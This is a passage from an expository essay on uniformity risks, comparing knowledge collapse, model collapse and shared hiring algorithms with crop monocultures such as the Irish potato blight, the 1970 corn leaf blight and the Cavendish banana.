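*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a different model, which explicitly includes majority and minority groups. Everyone starts with an equally good clue to some unknown quantity, so the best estimate is the plain average of all the clues. People then repeatedly adjust their beliefs towards those of their contacts, who are mostly from their own group, and towards the output of an AI system that learns from everyone's current beliefs. If the AI system's training data favour the majority, the minority's clues count for too little, and the error is larger when the groups are more segregated.

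Giving the minority extra weight in training can correct this when segregation is moderate but can introduce a new distortion when segregation is high. If the AI system retrains quickly, no range of weights reliably improves learning compared with having no AI across the plausible societies the researchers consider. Separate systems for particular communities or topics do reliably improve learning, and replacing them with one global system makes beliefs about at least one topic less accurate.

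### Why rare content disappears first

Models can also lose rare content when they learn from model-written text. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026) combines this effect with people's behaviour: people choose between working themselves, using AI and doing nothing, while AI gets worse as developers retrain it on its own output. The harm depends on how much incentive people had to do the work without AI and how severe the model collapse is.

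Model collapse affects rare content first, even if nobody filters anything out. Suppose 1% of texts contain a certain claim, and each text a model generates also has a 1% chance of containing it. If developers train the next model on only 100 of these generated texts, the chance that none of them contains the claim is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A claim that appears in half of all texts has practically no chance of vanishing this way.

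If the 1% claim is missing from the new texts, the next model can't learn it. Even if the claim is included, it can still be lost in a later round. The probability that it has disappeared is about 53% after two rounds and above 80% after ten. Sampling isn't biased against the claim, so its share may rise by chance in some rounds, but once the share falls to zero, it stays there until new text arrives from outside.

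A bigger sample protects the 1% claim, but rarer claims can still vanish. In a sample of 10,000 texts, a claim that appears in one of every 10,000 texts has a 37% chance of vanishing in one round. *A Tale of Tails* (2024) describes this as a cutoff, where a sample of n items tends to lose anything rarer than about 1 in n.

Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, tested the process on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. Le trained a simple model, which predicts each word from the two before it, on part of the book. The model generated a new text of the same length, and Le trained the next model on that text. After 12 generations, Le counted how many of the rare words in the first training text, meaning those outside the 1,000 most common, were still present.

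| Training text for each new model | Rare words remaining |
| --- | --- |
| Only the previous model's output | 20% |
| 10% fresh text from the book | 49% |
| 30% fresh text | 75% |
| 50% fresh text | 86% |
| All earlier text kept and added to | 100% |

A calculation based on random sampling alone predicted the results in the first four rows almost exactly. Fresh text helped more than its own vocabulary would suggest, since the 10% portion contained only 15% of the rare words. Filtering for quality could cause much greater losses. When Le kept only generated text that looked plausible compared with another part of the book, just 2% of the rare words survived.

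Large models have more protection. Le repeated the experiment with OPT-125m, a small language model that had already learned from a wide range of text, and restarted from its original version for each generation. After ten generations on model-written text alone, 59% of the rare words remained, compared with 33% predicted by sampling. Developers can also keep their old training data, as in the last row of the table. Hodel and West have studied whether training several different models slows the loss.

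People with unusual preferences can also sustain variety. *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (2023) models an AI system that learns from what it produces for its users. The system's output eventually shrinks to a single point if all users' preferences lie within fixed limits, but it stays varied if people with very unusual preferences are common enough. Censoring or filtering out these people's views could therefore remove what keeps the output varied.

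However, old data and unusual users don't keep knowledge up to date. Le draws on Rogers' paradox, a result from the study of cultural evolution. Copying others is easier than finding things out, so more people copy, until they are no better off on average than if everyone had learned first-hand. In a changing world, some people must keep doing the harder work of finding out what is true now, or the copied knowledge becomes outdated.

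### Neglected knowledge and lost knowledge

The rare words that Le's models lost are all still in Darwin's book. Knowledge can likewise disappear from models' answers, or even from their training text, while people still have it. Peterson deliberately counts such cases as knowledge collapse, arguing that archived information is useless if everyone thinks it too difficult or pointless to look up. But neglected knowledge can be recovered, so it matters how far the process has gone.

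At first, chatbots might mention the mountain storage method less often, though a more specific question would still bring it up. Later models might have no information about it, even while a few old farmers use it and a booklet in the district museum describes it. A curious visitor could still learn it from the farmers or the booklet and pass it on. Once the farmers have died and the last record is gone, improving the chatbots cannot recover the method, and someone would have to invent it again.

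Peterson gives historical examples of both. The Romans' recipe for concrete was lost after the empire fell. Aristarchus of Samos proposed in the third century BCE that the Earth goes around the Sun, and Peterson suggests that later astronomers might have reconsidered the idea sooner if people had not neglected Aristarchus's works. Some knowledge survives only in a distorted form. Readers today know the early Christian teacher Basilides only through the writings of opponents, who sometimes misrepresented him.

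A written record may also preserve less than it seems to. The museum's booklet can give the dimensions of a grain store, but perhaps not how to judge by touch whether the grain is dry enough. Archives and seed banks can preserve something without keeping it in use. For the same reason, a study of chatbots' answers can show that models neglect a practice, but only asking people and searching records can show whether it is lost.

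### Easier access to obscure knowledge

The main objection is that models also make obscure, foreign-language and specialist knowledge much easier to reach. A beekeeper in Portugal can ask about a disease described only in Korean journals and get an answer in Portuguese within seconds. Without a chatbot, the beekeeper would probably never have learned that the journals existed. For many questions, people without AI would likely do no research at all, so its answers may widen what people know even if they cover less than an archive does.

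This challenges a central assumption in Peterson's simulation, that AI makes only common knowledge easier to get. If AI also made rare knowledge easier to get, people would have less reason to neglect it. *What and Whose Knowledge?* found that the variety of claims in models' answers had grown over three years, though it remained below that of web search. People had similar fears about older technologies. Peterson mentions the twelfth-century Chinese scholar Yeh Meng-te, who complained that the spread of books had led people to stop memorising and comparing texts, so that errors were repeated.

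Sourati and colleagues accept that LLMs give individuals better access to information, and that too much diversity can make it hard for people to communicate and work together. They respond to the historical comparison by arguing that books and search engines mostly supplied material that readers had to think through for themselves, whereas an LLM can also supply the reasoning and the wording.

Access also depends on knowing what to ask. The beekeeper with a sick hive has a reason to keep asking, but a young farmer who gets a good answer about storing grain has no reason to suspect that another method exists. Asking for a minority's view doesn't always produce it either. In an example from Sourati and colleagues, a model was asked for a visually impaired person's thoughts on immigration, and its answer began with an apology for being unable to "visually observe the nuances" of the US-Mexican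 border. They call such answers caricatures. Newer models may give better answers, but no model can describe a practice that nobody has recorded.

Finally, easier access doesn't by itself produce new knowledge. The beekeeper in Portugal gets an answer only because Korean researchers studied the disease and published what they found. Acemoglu and colleagues found that better pooling of discoveries always makes a community better off and more resistant to collapse, which supports the objection. But when they let AI both improve the pooling and give personal advice, collapse remained possible unless the improvement in pooling was very strong.

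## The view that uniformity is mostly harmless or can be repaired

Critics of monoculture may underrate what people gain from chatbots, and Hedden and Raghavan argue that they also overrate the harm. Raghavan helped to prove in 2021 that a shared algorithm can leave firms worse off. That theorem is compatible with the later paper because it shows that harm is possible, whereas Hedden and Raghavan ask how likely and how large the harm is, and whether better design could remove it. They conclude that the most common objections to monoculture fail and that the others, including the worry that nobody retries a neglected option, are not decisive. They distrust quick comparisons with farming, but the enormous rise in harvests from modern cultivars is evidence for their side.

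### The same people shut out everywhere

The best-known objection concerns the people whom algorithms judge. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) argue that a single employer who interviews only people with purple shoelaces doesn't wrong the others, since employers have no general duty to choose well, but that this changes when many employers use the same algorithm. Suppose the few graduates of Williams College in a set of training data all happened to be poor employees. An algorithm that learned this pattern would reject later Williams graduates, and if most employers used it, those graduates would have almost nowhere else to apply. Creel and Hellman argue that shutting someone out of work or credit altogether needs a justification, and that an accidental pattern in the data isn't one.

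Standard fairness tests could miss the problem, because an algorithm can treat every social group equally well on average and still misjudge the same individual each time. Breaking up a monopoly might not help either, since rival companies may train on the same data. When Creel and Hellman wrote, more than a third of the Fortune 100 companies used screening software from one firm, HireVue.

Hedden and Raghavan reply that if 100 people apply for 90 jobs and employers fill every job, ten people go without, whichever algorithms the employers use. Even when firms share an algorithm, rejection by one doesn't mean rejection by all, because once the first firm has hired its favourite, the next hires the runner-up. A shared algorithm would shut out more people if each firm hired everyone above a fixed score, but only because firms using independent algorithms would then create more jobs.

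The count assumes that employers fill every job. If they share a ranking, they may all pursue the same few candidates, so some jobs could go unfilled. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) takes the shared ranking as given and examines how firms should choose candidates when others are pursuing the same people.

The number of applicants left without a job also doesn't show which applicants they are. Suppose there is one job for every two applicants, true ability follows a normal distribution, and the error in each estimate of ability has half the standard deviation of true ability. If all firms share one estimate, an applicant who is better than 60% of the others has about a 31% chance of getting no job. If very many firms make independent estimates, Peng and Garg's theorem implies that this chance falls towards zero, and someone from the weaker half goes without a job instead.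 Sharing an algorithm can therefore leave more of the stronger applicants jobless even when the total number of jobless applicants stays the same.

Critics also fear that a shared algorithm could exclude an entire ethnic group, arguing that one algorithm is more likely to be badly biased than all 90 are. Hedden and Raghavan point out that people can miss out even if no algorithm ranks them last. If each of the 90 firms has a different favourite, someone whom every algorithm ranks second gets no job. Which arrangement is riskier depends on the bias. If every available algorithm ranks some group last, a group is certain to lose out when firms share one, but might not when they use separate ones. If no algorithm does this, a shared one can't exclude a whole group, but separate ones could still do so by accident. A single algorithm is also easier to inspect for discrimination than the combined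 effect of 90.

Separate algorithms don't guarantee that people take turns, either. Suppose one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. The firms hire A and C, and B is left out. If both rankings reverse the next year, B is left out again. If the firms shared one ranking, reversing it would bring in whoever had been last.

Hedden and Raghavan argue that separate algorithms aren't necessarily fairer just because they give more people a chance. This holds even if fairness requires chances in proportion to merit. If one applicant deserves a 90% chance of a job and another 10%, giving it to the first for certain is closer to that ideal than tossing a coin.

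### Decisions with no fixed number of places

These replies work for jobs because a job that one person loses goes to someone else. Hedden and Raghavan give film awards as an exception. Every awards show can name the same best actor, so a shared ranking would leave more actors without a prize. They expect competition to limit the effect, since few people would watch the later shows if the winner were always the same. Drug companies have a similar reason to use a shared algorithm in different ways, because only one of them can patent a given compound.

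Patients have less protection against shared errors in medical diagnosis, which Hedden and Raghavan leave to future work, because when one patient's disease is missed, no other patient receives the diagnosis instead. Suppose three doctors each have a 10% chance of missing a rare disease. If their errors are independent, all three miss it in one case in 1,000. If all three rely on the same program, which also misses it 10% of the time, the second and third opinions add nothing, and one in ten patients with the disease goes undiagnosed.

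As with diagnoses, there is no fixed number of factual claims that people must accept, so everyone can reject a true one at once. The reply that works best for hiring therefore does little to defend a chatbot that gives millions of people the same wrong answer.

Creel and Hellman's own remedy is to keep several algorithms of about equal accuracy and pick one at random for each decision. Suppose two algorithms each make one mistake among 1,000 applicants, the first by rejecting Alice and the second by rejecting Juan. If every firm uses the first, Alice never gets an interview. If five firms each choose between the two at random, the chance that all five reject Alice is 1 in 32, and the firms lose no accuracy.

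The remedy works only if at least one algorithm judges Alice correctly, and it's possible that none will if the shared training data lacks people like her. Cohen and colleagues point to another partial repair, for joint failures averaged over the whole population. Under certain conditions, a developer can split one dataset in half, train a model on each half, and get a better guarantee against joint failure than the standard one for a single model trained on everything.

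### How much firms can lose by choosing freely

Robert Kleinberg (not Jon Kleinberg, of the 2021 theorem) and colleagues asked how much joint value firms can lose when each chooses its own source of advice. They measured this by the price of anarchy, which is the highest joint value the firms could achieve divided by their joint value in the worst equilibrium. In an equilibrium, no firm would gain by changing its source alone. They proved that this ratio is at most 2 for any number of firms and any mix of private and shared rankings, so firms in equilibrium get at least half of the best possible total.

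The proof requires that swapping a better candidate with a worse one ranked below, while everyone else stays in place, never produces a more likely ranking. The Mallows model meets this condition, and so do rankings with independent, normally distributed errors.

The argument compares the best arrangement with an equilibrium in which the firms hire in the same order. For each firm, the comparison depends on whether the candidate the firm would hire in the best arrangement is still available when its turn comes in the equilibrium.

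- If candidates who have already gone make up at least half of the best total, the equilibrium contains that half, because other firms have hired them.
- If not, more than half of the best total comes from candidates who are still available. Each firm could switch to the source it would use in the best arrangement and, on average, do at least as well as hiring that candidate. Since no firm gains by switching, the firms must already be getting at least half of the best total.

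The bound still allows a very large loss, and Kleinberg and colleagues give an example that comes arbitrarily close to the bound. In the version with 100 firms, one candidate in an enormous pool is worth 1, another is worth 0.98, and everyone else is worth nothing. One shared ranking puts the best candidate first and the rest in random order. Another puts both valuable candidates at random positions in the top 100.

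If all the firms use the second ranking, they hire both valuable candidates, for a total of 1.98. If they all use the first, they get the best candidate and almost certainly miss the other, for a total of about 1. But no firm gains by switching away from the first ranking on its own. Staying gives it a 1% chance of hiring first and getting the best candidate, worth 0.01 on average, while switching alone is worth 0.009998. Both arrangements are monocultures, so the loss comes from settling on the wrong shared source. Losses from sharing a source at all were far smaller in the 2021 paper's examples.

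Misleading advice weakens the guarantee. If the correct order of two candidates can be less likely than the reverse, but is always at least (1 − δ) times as likely, the bound becomes

**price of anarchy ≤ 1 + 1/(1 − δ)²**

With δ = 0 this gives 2, so firms can be sure of only half of the best total. With δ = 0.5 it gives 5, and they can be sure of only a fifth. If there is no limit on how misleading the advice can be, the possible loss grows in proportion to the number of firms.

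Even with good advice, the bound applies only to the average value firms obtain, so it doesn't rule out a joint collapse like that of the 100 banks with one model. It also compares the equilibrium with the best use of the sources that exist. If the last independent evaluators have closed because everyone adopted the shared algorithm, that benchmark falls too, and the bound doesn't include the loss.

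Hedden and Raghavan use the result to answer Peng and Garg, in whose market independent judgements do much better than a shared algorithm. Their answer is that firms will go and find independent information if they would profit from it. This is plausible for employers, who keep the good candidates they discover, but Kleinberg and colleagues leave open how large the loss is in Peng and Garg's market. Someone who checks a chatbot's answer against an archive also has a weaker incentive, since other people may get most of the benefit from any correction.

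### Combining many judgements in one system

A shared system can be an ensemble, which combines the outputs of several models, for instance by averaging their scores. If every firm uses the same ensemble, the result is still a monoculture, but each decision draws on information from all the models in the ensemble.

Hedden and Raghavan simulated firms hiring from 1,000 candidates, whose true values followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate of a candidate's value included a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. In the ordinary monoculture, all firms shared one estimate of each candidate. In the polyculture, each firm had its own estimate, and in the shared ensemble, all firms used the average of those separate estimates. Hires were best under the ensemble, slightly worse under the polyculture and worst under the ordinary monoculture. This order held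 for every number of firms they tried, whether firms hired in turn or all at once.

A short calculation gives the size of the ensemble's advantage. With perfect information, firms would hire people who are better than the average applicant by some amount. If firms choose by an estimate whose error has standard deviation σ, their hires are better by, on average, a fraction 1/√(1 + σ²) of that amount.

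| What the firms share | σ | Share of the best possible advantage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One estimate | 0.50 | 89.4% |
| Average of 10, independent errors | 0.16 | 98.8% |
| Average of 100, independent errors | 0.05 | 99.9% |
| Average of 10, error correlation 0.8 | 0.45 | 91.1% |
| Average of 100, error correlation 0.8 | 0.45 | 91.3% |

Ten independent estimates remove most of the loss, but 100 strongly correlated ones remove less than a fifth of it. Hedden and Raghavan raise correlation as a problem for polyculture, because separate evaluators also make the same mistakes. Human hiring managers, for example, tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with non-native accents. The last two rows show that correlation weakens their own remedy too.

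They also doubt that ensembles are practical. One firm might give applicants a personality test while another looks at their social media. Each source adds only a little, so a central designer may decide that neither is worth the cost of collecting and cleaning the data. To include hiring managers' individual judgements, each manager would have to assess every candidate, which could defeat the purpose of automating the work. An ensemble also needs its members to keep forming separate judgements even when nobody uses those judgements on their own.

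### What modern cultivars have gained

Farmers had strong reasons to give up their landraces. In the 1960s, international research centres began releasing high-yielding varieties of rice, wheat and maize, and later of other crops, in what became the Green Revolution. *Two Blades of Grass* (Gollin, Hansen and Wingender, 2021) estimated the effects in 90 developing countries by comparing crops that already had such varieties with crops that did not yet. The new varieties raised food-crop yields by 44% between 1965 and 2010, and farmers gained more by moving land and labour to the improved crops. Delaying the Green Revolution by ten years would have lowered income per person in 2010 by 17%. The higher yields also tended to reduce the amount of farmland.

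A gain of that size can outweigh many bad years. If a cultivar yields 1.44 tonnes and a landrace reliably yields 1 tonne, the cultivar could fail completely in 30% of years and still produce slightly more in the long run. But the higher average would do little to help a family with no stored grain in a year when the harvest fails.

The 44% measures the effect of better breeding, though, and breeding depended on diversity. The research centres had collected many traditional varieties and crossed them on a new scale. In its early years, the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines made more than 2,500 crosses a year, while India's entire national rice programme had made a few dozen a year around 1960. High yields also didn't require everyone to plant the same variety, since farmers can grow several improved varieties side by side or mix them in one field. The figures therefore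 show what people would have lost by rejecting the new varieties, but they reveal little about what people would have lost by planting more than one.

Defenders of uniform crops can also point out that farmers change varieties. If breeders release a new cultivar before diseases adapt to the old one, and farmers switch in time, a region gets diversity over time that it lacks in any single season. Developers can replace a flawed AI model in the same way. Replacement helps only if the new variety has different weaknesses from the old, so breeders need different material to work with. A new model trained on the same text as its predecessor may have the same gaps.

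### Profit against the risk of a wipe-out

*Economic Profitability versus Ecological Entropy* (Weitzman, 2000) models the choice between high yields and safety from disease. It starts from the ecological finding that larger islands have more species, with the number roughly proportional to the area raised to a power between 0.24 and 0.34. Weitzman treats a crop as an island for its parasites. If the power is 0.3, growing a crop on ten times as much land eventually doubles the number of disease strains adapted to it. Since new strains take time to evolve, a spreading monoculture can look safe for years.

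Suppose a crop covers B plots and has S strains adapted to it, and each strain has a small chance ε of destroying any one plot. The probability that disease destroys every plot is then

[1 − (1 − ε)^S]^B

This is close to 1 when B is very small, because there are few plots to destroy, and close to 0 over a wide middle range. When B is extremely large, the accumulated strains bring it back towards 1, and the change can be abrupt. A farmer who plants more of a popular crop gives its diseases slightly more room to evolve but bears almost none of the added risk, so farmers left to themselves plant too much of the same crop.

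For very small ε, Weitzman proved that the best shares for society maximise profit plus λ times the entropy of the shares, where λ is the weight that society puts on security. This is the same entropy as in the Hill–Shannon formula. If tᵢ is the profit from growing one more unit of variety i, its best share is

**qᵢ = exp(tᵢ/λ) / Σ exp(tⱼ/λ)**

For two varieties, A and B, with A more profitable by one unit, the formula gives these shares:

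| Weight on security (λ) | Share of A | Share of B | Hill–Shannon diversity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 1.04 |
| 0.5 | 88.1% | 11.9% | 1.44 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 1.79 |

A society that cares moderately about security can still give most of its land to the best variety, but every variety keeps some share, even if growing it loses money. Weitzman considers the model's most lasting lesson to be that small amounts of many varieties are cheap insurance against catastrophe. An acre of each variety, or a store of its viable seed, would be enough.

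The model is deliberately crude. It leaves out the spread of disease between fields, and it doesn't determine how large a society's λ should be. Weitzman didn't expect the food supply to vanish suddenly and thought spending on crop protection was more likely to rise gradually. Breeders and chemists can usually defeat any one disease, but Weitzman asks whether "putting out fires as they arise" is a better use of money than planting fields that are less vulnerable to disease in the first place.

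The crop comparison fits AI best where someone can adapt to a popular model as a disease adapts to a popular crop. A seller who learns how to make the most popular chatbot recommend a product can reach all its users with one trick, whereas a factual error, such as a wrong boiling point, doesn't evolve. Hedden and Raghavan discuss a similar problem in hiring, where applicants might learn to raise their score without becoming any better at the job. A trick that works on one algorithm may fail on others, while real improvement should raise every score. But applicants could still find it easiest to game one firm's algorithm. An ensemble reduces the benefit of doing so. If it averages ten scores, adding 20 points to one raises the average by only 2.

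### When the shared answer is right

Agreement is not a problem when the shared answer is correct. Hedden and Raghavan remark that if one actor really was the best, perhaps that actor should win every award. Critics therefore need to show more than that models give similar answers to establish harm.

But this defence relies on the shared answer being right, and asking the same model again can't establish that. A shared model that is right on 98% of yes-or-no questions makes fewer mistakes than the majority of three independent sources that are each right on 90%, because that majority is right 97.2% of the time. But the shared model's users get no warning of the 2% it gets wrong. The three sources are all wrong on only 0.1% of questions, and in every other case where the majority is wrong, one source disagrees. To use that warning, people would have to investigate every disagreement, which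 means 27% of all questions, and the majority would be right in nine out of ten of those.

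## What crop epidemics show about uniformity

A popular crop, like a shared source of information, can be reliable for years before anyone discovers its weakness. Potatoes fed Ireland's poor, one kind of hybrid seed supplied most American maize growers, and one banana variety dominated the export trade, until each crop met a disease it couldn't resist. Each crop was uniform in some way, though the plants weren't always all one variety. The harm also depended on what people could eat or plant instead.

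### Potatoes in Ireland and its neighbours

Late blight, caused by the fungus-like organism *Phytophthora infestans*, rots the leaves and tubers of potatoes. Its spores travel on wind and rain. People first noticed it in Europe in June 1845, near Courtrai in Belgium, according to Vanhaute, Paping and Ó Gráda's *The European subsistence crisis of 1845–1850*. By autumn it had reached all of Ireland. The famine that followed killed about a million people there, an eighth of the population, and roughly another million emigrated.

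The popular explanation is that Irish farmers had planted one unusually weak variety. Teagasc (2020), Ireland's farm research body, says the Lumper was the main variety and was "especially susceptible" to blight. The Lumper, a watery potato, came from Scotland in the early nineteenth century. It displaced many local favourites because it gave large crops on poor soil and farmers considered it reliable.

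The economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda corrects part of this story. Irish farmers grew more varieties on the eve of the famine than most histories acknowledge, and complaints about the Lumper came mostly from the west. More importantly, he points out in *The Lumper Potato and the Famine* that every other variety commonly sown at the time also succumbed to blight.

Yoshida, Schuenemann and colleagues (2013), in *The rise and fall of the Phytophthora infestans lineage*, read the pathogen's DNA in 11 dried leaves collected in Europe and North America in the nineteenth century. They found that a single strain had caused the potato blight epidemic and persisted for at least 50 years. *Mining Herbaria for Plant Pathogen Genomes*, by Yoshida, Burbano and colleagues (2014), adds that the strain was probably not unusually aggressive and that the potatoes of the time were extremely susceptible.

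Some potatoes carry resistance genes, which let the plant detect a particular molecule from the pathogen and stop the infection. At least four known resistance genes would have let a plant detect the strain of the 1840s, so that strain would probably fail to infect most potatoes today. But breeders only began moving those genes from a wild Mexican species into cultivated potatoes in the early twentieth century. An Irish farmer who planted ten local varieties in 1845 would still have had none of them.

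European potatoes had some capacity to resist blight. The Champion, which a Scottish breeder raised in 1863, withstood the Irish blight epidemic of 1879 well. By 1894 it covered 80% of Ireland's potato land, so Irish farmers had replaced one dominant variety with another. More breeding before 1845 might have produced something like the Champion earlier, but breeders had no reason to select for resistance to a disease that had not yet reached Europe.

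The disease alone can't explain the death toll either, because other countries lost as much of their potato crop. Vanhaute and colleagues compiled these estimates:

| Place | Potatoes eaten per person per day before the blight | Fall in potato yields, 1845 | Fall in potato yields, 1846 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ireland | 2.1 kg | about 30% | about 88% |
| Belgium | 0.5–0.6 kg | 87% | 43% |
| Netherlands | 0.7 kg | 71% | 56% |
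| Prussia | 1.0–1.1 kg | no figure | 47% |
| France | 0.5 kg | 20% | 19% |

Belgium's potato harvest in 1845 was as bad as Ireland's in 1846, and half of Belgium's rye failed that year too. Yet Belgium had only 40,000–50,000 excess deaths from 1846 to 1848, about 1% of its population. Most Belgians ate bread as well as potatoes. In Ireland, labourers and their families, who made up two-fifths of the population, ate about 3 kg of potatoes a day and could afford little else.

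Policy widened the gap. Belgium banned food exports in September 1845, and its imports of bread grain doubled and then tripled. Local authorities in the worst-hit parts of Flanders gave some aid to about two-fifths of the people. In Ireland, the British government cut smallholders' entitlement to relief in 1847, while the famine continued, partly because it wanted to remake Irish rural society. Many landlords evicted their tenants. Some historians argue that no government of the time could have made up such a large shortage. Vanhaute and colleagues reply that the British authorities still had choices and made them on ideological grounds.

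People in the Scottish Highlands ate nearly as many potatoes as the Irish and lost about 80% of the crop in 1846, but far fewer of them died. The population at risk was smaller, many people could find work in the industrial Lowlands, and landlords and the Free Church of Scotland organised relief. Planting more kinds of potato would have done little for Ireland in 1845, but other foods, other ways to earn money and better relief would all have saved lives.

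### One cytoplasm in many kinds of maize

American maize in 1970 is a clearer case of hidden uniformity. Farmers could choose among many hybrids with different names and parents, but most shared one component that breeders had added to save labour.

To make hybrid maize seed, a company crosses two inbred lines, which breeders have self-pollinated until the plants within each line are nearly identical. The company grows the lines in neighbouring rows and harvests seed from only one, the mother line. Maize carries its male flowers in a tassel at the top of the plant, so to prevent self-pollination, workers had to pull the tassels off the mother plants by hand each summer.

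Plants that make no working pollen don't need this treatment. *Cytoplasmic sterility in corn* reports that the botanist Paul Mangelsdorf found such plants in the mid-1930s in a Texas variety called Mexican June. Their sterility came from the cytoplasm, the part of the cell outside the nucleus. Cytoplasm contains mitochondria, small structures that supply energy and have a few genes of their own. A maize plant inherits its mitochondria only from its mother, so every seed from a sterile mother carries the trait.

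This made the trait easy to put into any line. A breeder pollinates a sterile plant with the line to be converted, then repeatedly pollinates the offspring with that same line. Each cross halves what remains of the original plant's nuclear genes. After six crosses, an average of 1/64, or about 1.6%, remain, while the cytoplasm is still entirely the Texas type. Breeders could therefore give the same cytoplasm to lines that otherwise had little in common. So that farmers' crops would produce pollen, breeders used father lines with genes that restored fertility, or mixed in some ordinary seed.

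Breeders knew of other sterile cytoplasms, but until 1970 nearly all male-sterile maize used the Texas type, according to North Dakota State University's *Maternal Inheritance and Maternal Effects*. Estimates usually put the Texas type's share of the 1970 crop at about 85%. Sidik (2023), in *The Next Pandemic Could Strike Crops, Not People*, puts it at up to 90% and describes Texas maize as a single variety. That description makes the problem sound more visible than it was, because many different varieties carried the Texas cytoplasm.

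The Texas cytoplasm contains a gene that formed when pieces of two other mitochondrial genes joined. *Transformation and analysis of tobacco plant var Petit havana with T-urf13 gene* reports that about 88% of the resulting protein comes from a stretch of DNA that normally codes for no protein. The protein, URF13, sits in the inner membrane of the mitochondria. Researchers have tied it to male sterility, though they don't know exactly how it stops pollen from forming. It also makes the plant sensitive to a poison called T-toxin. When the toxin binds to URF13, the membrane leaks and the cell loses its energy supply, so maize without URF13 isn't vulnerable in this way.

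The toxin comes from the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight. The fungus's older form, race O, did little damage. Haridas, González and colleagues (2023), in *T-Toxin Virulence Genes*, found that the newer race T carries about a million extra letters of DNA, including ten known genes for making the toxin. These genes have the same order and position in strains from widely separated places, which suggests that race T arose only once. This genetic change made the fungus much more damaging to maize with one unusual gene, which seed companies had already put into most of the nation's crop.

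Counting varieties could not have revealed this. If farmers planted 100 equally popular hybrids, 85 with Texas cytoplasm and 15 with normal cytoplasm, the Hill–Shannon diversity would be 100 by name but about 1.5 by cytoplasm.

*Managing Global Genetic Resources* (1993), a US National Research Council review of how crops become vulnerable, gives official figures for 1969 that do show maize was fairly uniform. Six inbred lines contributed to the hybrids on at least 71% of maize land. By these figures, which did not measure the cytoplasm, peas looked more exposed than maize, because two varieties covered 96% of the pea crop.

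### Warnings, losses and luck

*Southern Corn Leaf Blight* (Bruns, 2017) dates the discovery of the new race to 1961, in the Philippines. The discovery gave scientists some warning, but it was little help to American breeders, who could not test their plants against a race absent from their fields. The National Research Council describes this as a general obstacle, since nobody can measure how badly a disease will affect a new variety where the disease doesn't occur.

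According to Farm Progress (2020), observers saw the blight in southern states in 1968 and in the Corn Belt, the main maize region of the Midwest, in 1969. At about the same time, a different fungus caused yellow leaf blight in Wisconsin, which was also worse on maize with Texas cytoplasm. UW–Madison Plant Pathology's *Yellow Leaf Blight of Corn* (2025) treats that disease as a lesson in the vulnerability of genetic monoculture.

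In the spring of 1970, the plant pathologist Art Hooker identified the danger. AgWeb's *When the Corn Died* quotes him as saying that although hybrids differed, "the cytoplasm of the American corn crop is essentially uniform". It was too late to change that spring's planting, because companies had grown the seed the summer before.

A warm, wet season then favoured the fungus. Bruns puts the loss at 15% of the crop, worth $1 billion at the time. Balint-Kurti and Pataky (2024), in *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic*, estimate about 16%, or $8 billion in today's money. If 85% of the crop was susceptible and the rest lost nothing, a national loss of 16% means that susceptible maize lost about 19% of its yield on average. Losses varied greatly from place to place. The blight reached Minnesota only in July and appeared on about 15% of the maize land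 there.

Balint-Kurti and Pataky object to the textbook account, in which breeders made a catastrophic mistake by ignoring the dangers of uniformity. They see the epidemic as an unlucky result of a useful technology, and stress that it lasted only one year. Race T was indeed bad luck, since it needed a rare genetic event and then the right weather. But it could damage fields across half a continent in one summer because of the shared cytoplasm. Given the early reports, it is also hard to say that nobody could have seen the risk.

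Planting more hybrids would have helped only if some had a different cytoplasm. Farmers could not identify the cytoplasm from a hybrid's name, because the same hybrid could exist in both forms. For example, in *Ear-Rotting Potential of Helminthosporium maydis Race T in Corn*, Calvert and Zuber (1973) infected ears of two strains of the hybrid Pioneer 3306, one with male-sterile cytoplasm and one with normal cytoplasm. A farmer could therefore get rid of the weakness by buying the same hybrid from hand-detasselled mothers, but not by switching to another hybrid with Texas cytoplasm.

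### Two bananas in succession

Export bananas are even more uniform than maize. They have no seeds, so growers plant shoots from existing plants or copies raised in a laboratory, and all the plants of a variety are virtually identical. Until the 1950s the main export banana was the Gros Michel. A soil fungus, *Fusarium oxysporum*, causes Panama disease by entering the plant's roots and blocking the vessels that carry water. No fungicide cures an infected plant, and the fungus can survive in the soil for decades.

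The disease spread slowly, in infected shoots, in water and in soil on boots and machinery. As it destroyed tens of thousands of hectares of Gros Michel in Latin America during the first half of the twentieth century, fruit companies cleared new land and planted the same banana. They put off changing varieties for decades because Gros Michel shipped well and customers liked it. By the 1960s most exporters had switched to the Cavendish, which resisted the strain of the fungus that had ruined Gros Michel.

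The switch saved the trade but left it dependent on one banana. Cavendish now makes up about half of all bananas grown and nearly all of those exported. A different strain, tropical race 4 (TR4), kills it. Growers in Taiwan saw Cavendish plants wilting in the late 1960s, and TR4 later spread through South-East Asia, China and northern Australia. It had reached the Middle East and Mozambique by 2013, Colombia by 2019, Peru by 2021 and Venezuela by 2023. TR4 is now established in South America, which supplies much of the world's export fruit.

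TR4 has ruined many plantations, but it hasn't caused a sudden worldwide shortage. World banana exports were still close to 20 million tonnes a year in the early 2020s. TR4 is a soil fungus, so it spreads more slowly than windborne spores, and quarantine can delay it. But its damage lasts longer. American farmers could plant maize again in the same fields the next spring, whereas a grower with TR4 in the soil may be unable to grow Cavendish there for decades.

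More varieties would have helped if they resisted the fungus, as Cavendish resisted the earlier strain. Simply adding more varieties would not be enough now, because TR4 also attacks Gros Michel and several others. Some wild bananas are resistant, and in 2024 Australian regulators approved a Cavendish plant that researchers had given a resistance gene from a wild relative.

### Many names and one shared weakness

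In all three epidemics, the damage depended on how much of the crop shared a weakness to the disease. The National Research Council calls a crop genetically vulnerable when its genes make it uniformly susceptible to some hazard. Uniformity in other traits, such as height or ripening time, does no harm by itself. Genetically diverse plants can also share a fatal weakness, although the Council considers this unusual. American chestnut trees were diverse, yet an imported fungus destroyed nearly all of them.

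A rough formula separates the parts of a loss:

**share of harvest lost = s × r × d**

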